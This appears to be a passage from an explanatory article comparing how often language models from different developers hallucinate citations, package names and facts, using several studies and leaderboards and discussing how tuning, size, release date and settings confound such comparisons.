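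Both rates are well above the overall 41.7%, so the total must also include citations from another kind of prompt with a lower rate. The paper's appendix describes one in which the model had to choose five papers from a list of candidates. If the listed papers were real, nearly all of these citations should pass.

Naser doesn't give this explanation or a separate rate for the lists, but the published numbers are consistent with it. The totals imply 6,060 responses to requests for papers from memory and 6,060 to requests for papers from a list. The instructions asked for at least eight papers from memory and five from a list, so about 8 in every 13 citations would come from memory. If 64.6% (the midpoint of the two framings) of those failed and none of the others did, the overall failure rate would be 39.7%.

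This mixture also makes the ranking of models less reliable. GPT-5-mini named about three papers per response, while the eight models outside the GPT-5 family named 5.6 to 7.4. If GPT-5-mini chose five papers from every list, 3,030 of its 3,555 citations came from lists. Its 406 failures would then be 77% of the 525 papers it named from memory.

That figure is only an illustration. The same assumption can't be right for GPT-5-nano, which had 767 failures and would be left with only 263 citations. Still, GPT-5-mini's low rate may come largely from how rarely it cites from memory. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the two models to cite only when confident. That would help users, but it wouldn't mean the models know the literature better.

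In the audit's control condition, the instructions told the models not to cite any papers, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause models to hallucinate them, and that models have no tendency to do so on their own. But the result shows only that all ten models can follow the instruction, not what they would do without it.

### Filtering by agreement and repetition

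Naser tested two ways to pick out real papers without looking them up. One is to keep only the papers that several models name in response to the same prompt. The other is to give one model the same prompt three times and keep the papers that recur.

| Papers named by | Share found in the databases |
|---|---|
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |
| One model, in one run of three | 28.6% |
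| One model, in at least two runs | 88.9% |

A paper has one correct title and countless possible wrong ones, so two models that both know the paper will give the same title, but two models that guess will rarely match. Naser describes hallucinated citations as "stochastic" and real ones as stable.

Invented package names are less random than this. In the repeat test by Spracklen and colleagues, 43% of them recurred in all ten runs. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so checking whether those models agree would not catch them. Package names are short and follow conventions, so different models can more easily invent the same one.

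Zheng and colleagues found less agreement between models in their study of Rust. About three-quarters of the distinct invented names, excluding names from the standard library, came from only one model. This is compatible with Churilov's result because a few shared names can account for many of the occurrences.

The citation filters may also look better than they are. The paper doesn't report whether the analysis included the prompts with candidate lists. If it did, the models' answers would often have matched because they were drawn from the same real papers. The filters also discard real papers, since about one in six of the titles given by only one model was real. These are likely to be less famous papers that a researcher doesn't already know.

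Models from the same developer provide a weaker check on each other. Naser measured the overlap between two models as the number of titles both named divided by the number either named. The overlap was 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano and 0.31 for the two Llama models, but between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs.

### Open and closed models on code and hard questions

Zheng and colleagues compared three commercial models with three open-weight ones on 2,794 Rust programming tasks. On average, 23.3% of the packages the commercial models named and 20.8% of those the open models named were not in the study's list of real packages. Commercial models had both the lowest rate, 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the highest, 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.

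This is not good evidence that open models invent fewer packages. The study often mistook parts of Rust's standard library for invented packages, so a model's measured rate depends partly on how it writes references to that library. In the study's temperature test, the choice of model had a statistically significant effect on the rate, but temperature did not.

Other studies do find that closed models hallucinate less. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues reported that commercial models invented at least 5.2% of the packages they recommended and open models 21.7%, though many of the open models were small. In Churilov's later test, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate close to those of the four closed models, so most of the gap had disappeared for the best open models.

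In the cited answers that Fan and colleagues checked, the open-weight models still hallucinated more than the closed ones. Without web search, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 had hallucination rates of about 76% to 77%, compared with 54% to 72% for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The difference would be larger for someone using Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 with search.

Publishing a model's parameters can't itself change how often the model hallucinates, because the same parameters give the same probabilities whether or not anyone can download them. A gap between open and closed models must therefore come from which models companies choose to publish, or from the software and services around them.

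### Summaries and factual recall

Public leaderboards compare many more models than most papers do, but they measure different skills. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, gives each model about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens and asks it to summarise each one using only the information in it. A program Vectara developed scores each summary between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, leaving out articles the model declined to summarise.

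*AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and supplies no source text, so the model has to answer from memory or abstain. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, shows how much a model's rank can depend on the test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it ranked first of 40 models on the main *AA-Omniscience* score and was 14 points more accurate than the next model, Grok 4. In the same month, it did not make the top 25 on summaries.

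| Test | Gemini 3 Pro's result | Place |
|---|---|---|
| *AA-Omniscience*, right minus wrong | 13 | 1st of 40 |
| *AA-Omniscience*, accuracy | 54% | 1st of 40 |
| SimpleQA, accuracy (Kalai and colleagues) | 71% | 1st of 4 |
| Vectara, summaries that failed | 13.6% | Outside the top 25 |

These results are compatible. Gemini 3 Pro knew more facts than its rivals, and on *AA-Omniscience* it rarely abstained. Knowing many facts doesn't help a model summarize an article and could make its score worse, because a true detail that isn't in the article counts as a hallucination. Nobody has tested whether this explains Gemini's result. The gap is too large to be chance, since the sampling error on a rate of 13.6% is under half a point with 7,700 articles.

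Google also had the best model on the same leaderboard, the small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which failed on only 3.3% of the articles. DeepSeek's results also varied widely. DeepSeek V3.2 was not far behind the leader, while the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 failed on more than 10%, as did GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. A model can be a reasonable choice for writing accurate summaries but a poor one for answering questions from memory.

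Vectara's figures depend on how well its program recognises unsupported claims. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper by Vectara's researchers, describes limits in existing detectors and introduces a different method, in which a language model judges new answers using examples that people have already marked. Vectara's measured hallucination rates also rose considerably when it replaced its old articles with longer and harder ones, so percentages from the old and new leaderboards aren't comparable.

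### The latest standings and the reported 4.2%

When *AA-Omniscience* was first released in November 2025, Anthropic's models stood out for low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models stood out for accuracy. At the start of November 2026, the lowest hallucination rates on the current edition were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+, according to Artificial Analysis. Both Gemini models are from Google, whose earlier Gemini 3 Pro had guessed at almost everything.

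The best main scores are 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 got their scores.

| Share of all questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | About 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | About 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | About 37% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 11% | About 69% |

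Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about nine more right than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher at the actual penalty of one point per wrong answer, but Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher if the penalty were less than about half a point.

Shortly afterwards, Voss (2026) reported a lower figure for Gemini 4 Carbon in the news item *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. Voss attributes the 4.2% figure to an update of *AA-Omniscience* on 7 November 2026 and calls it the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. The news item doesn't name the model's setting or explain the drop from 11%.

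The update may have included a new setting or a new version of the model. The 4.2% may instead belong to Gemini 4 Argon, which already had a rate of 4%. It could also be a share of all questions, since Carbon answers about 5% of them wrong. Until Artificial Analysis's own page confirms the lower figure, 11% is the safer one to use.

A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean a model is good. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest rate in older standings from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. A model that small can't know the answers to many specialist questions, so it must have declined most of them.

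Hallucination rates that developers publish about their own models need even more care. The fall from 12.2% to 4.2% that The Next Web reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came from an early version of the launch announcement. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the rates changed later that day, to 9.4% for the older model and 2% for Astra. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. The change made Astra's advantage over its predecessor look nearly five-fold instead of about three-fold, and OpenAI kept changing the figure afterwards.

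### What the source of a model can stand for

Models from different developers differ in several ways, including training data, tuning, size, release date and default settings. Most comparisons between developers change all of these together. The table lists results that come closer to changing only one.

| What differs | Models compared | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Llama 3.1 8B with a right-or-wrong reward, or with TruthRL | 63% or 21% of questions |
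| Size | Llama 4 Scout, or the larger Maverick | 49% or 34% of citations |
| Release | Claude Haiku 3.5, or 4.5 | 49% or 57% of citations |
| Settings | Claude Opus 4.5 without web search, or with it | 60% or 30% on average |

Tuning has the largest effect here. Both versions of Llama come from the same model pretrained by Meta, but whoever did the last stage of training determined whether each version would guess. Knowing that a product is built on Llama is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave, and the same is true of any open-weight model that other companies adapt.

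The effect of model size depends on the task. In Naser's audit, the larger model did better in both the Llama 4 and GPT-5 families, even on the lenient measure. In the Rust study, size made almost no difference. Two model families are too few for a general rule about citations, especially since GPT-5-mini's low rate may come from naming fewer papers.

An effect of release date is easy to mistake for an effect of openness or the developer's nationality. If a study compares this year's closed models with last year's open ones, a gap may only show that models have improved in between. But release date alone doesn't reliably predict how much a model hallucinates, as the two Haiku models show. Someone who replaces a model with its successor has to test the new model on the task they care about.

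Default settings are the easiest of these to overlook, because a chatbot's users may not know whether it is searching the web or how long it is allowed to reason. Artificial Analysis lists some models several times, once for each setting. The company that runs an open-weight model makes many of these choices. In Roig's tests, such a choice probably explains why DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated more than twice as often on one set of servers as on another.

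The effect of training data is the hardest to isolate because developers rarely publish what they used. Naser found that between 77% and 92% of the real papers each model cited were free to read online, compared with about half of all published papers. The two models with the lowest hallucination rates had the highest shares of free papers. Training on more open papers may make citations more accurate, or accurate models may cite famous papers, which are more often free to read. The share of free papers was high for every model, so it probably reflects what is available online more than any one developer's choices.

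A fair test of whether openness affects hallucination would compare open and closed models from one developer that match in size, age and settings. OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison, because the company publishes the parameters of GPT-OSS-120B but not those of GPT-5. Both had hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara's summarization test.
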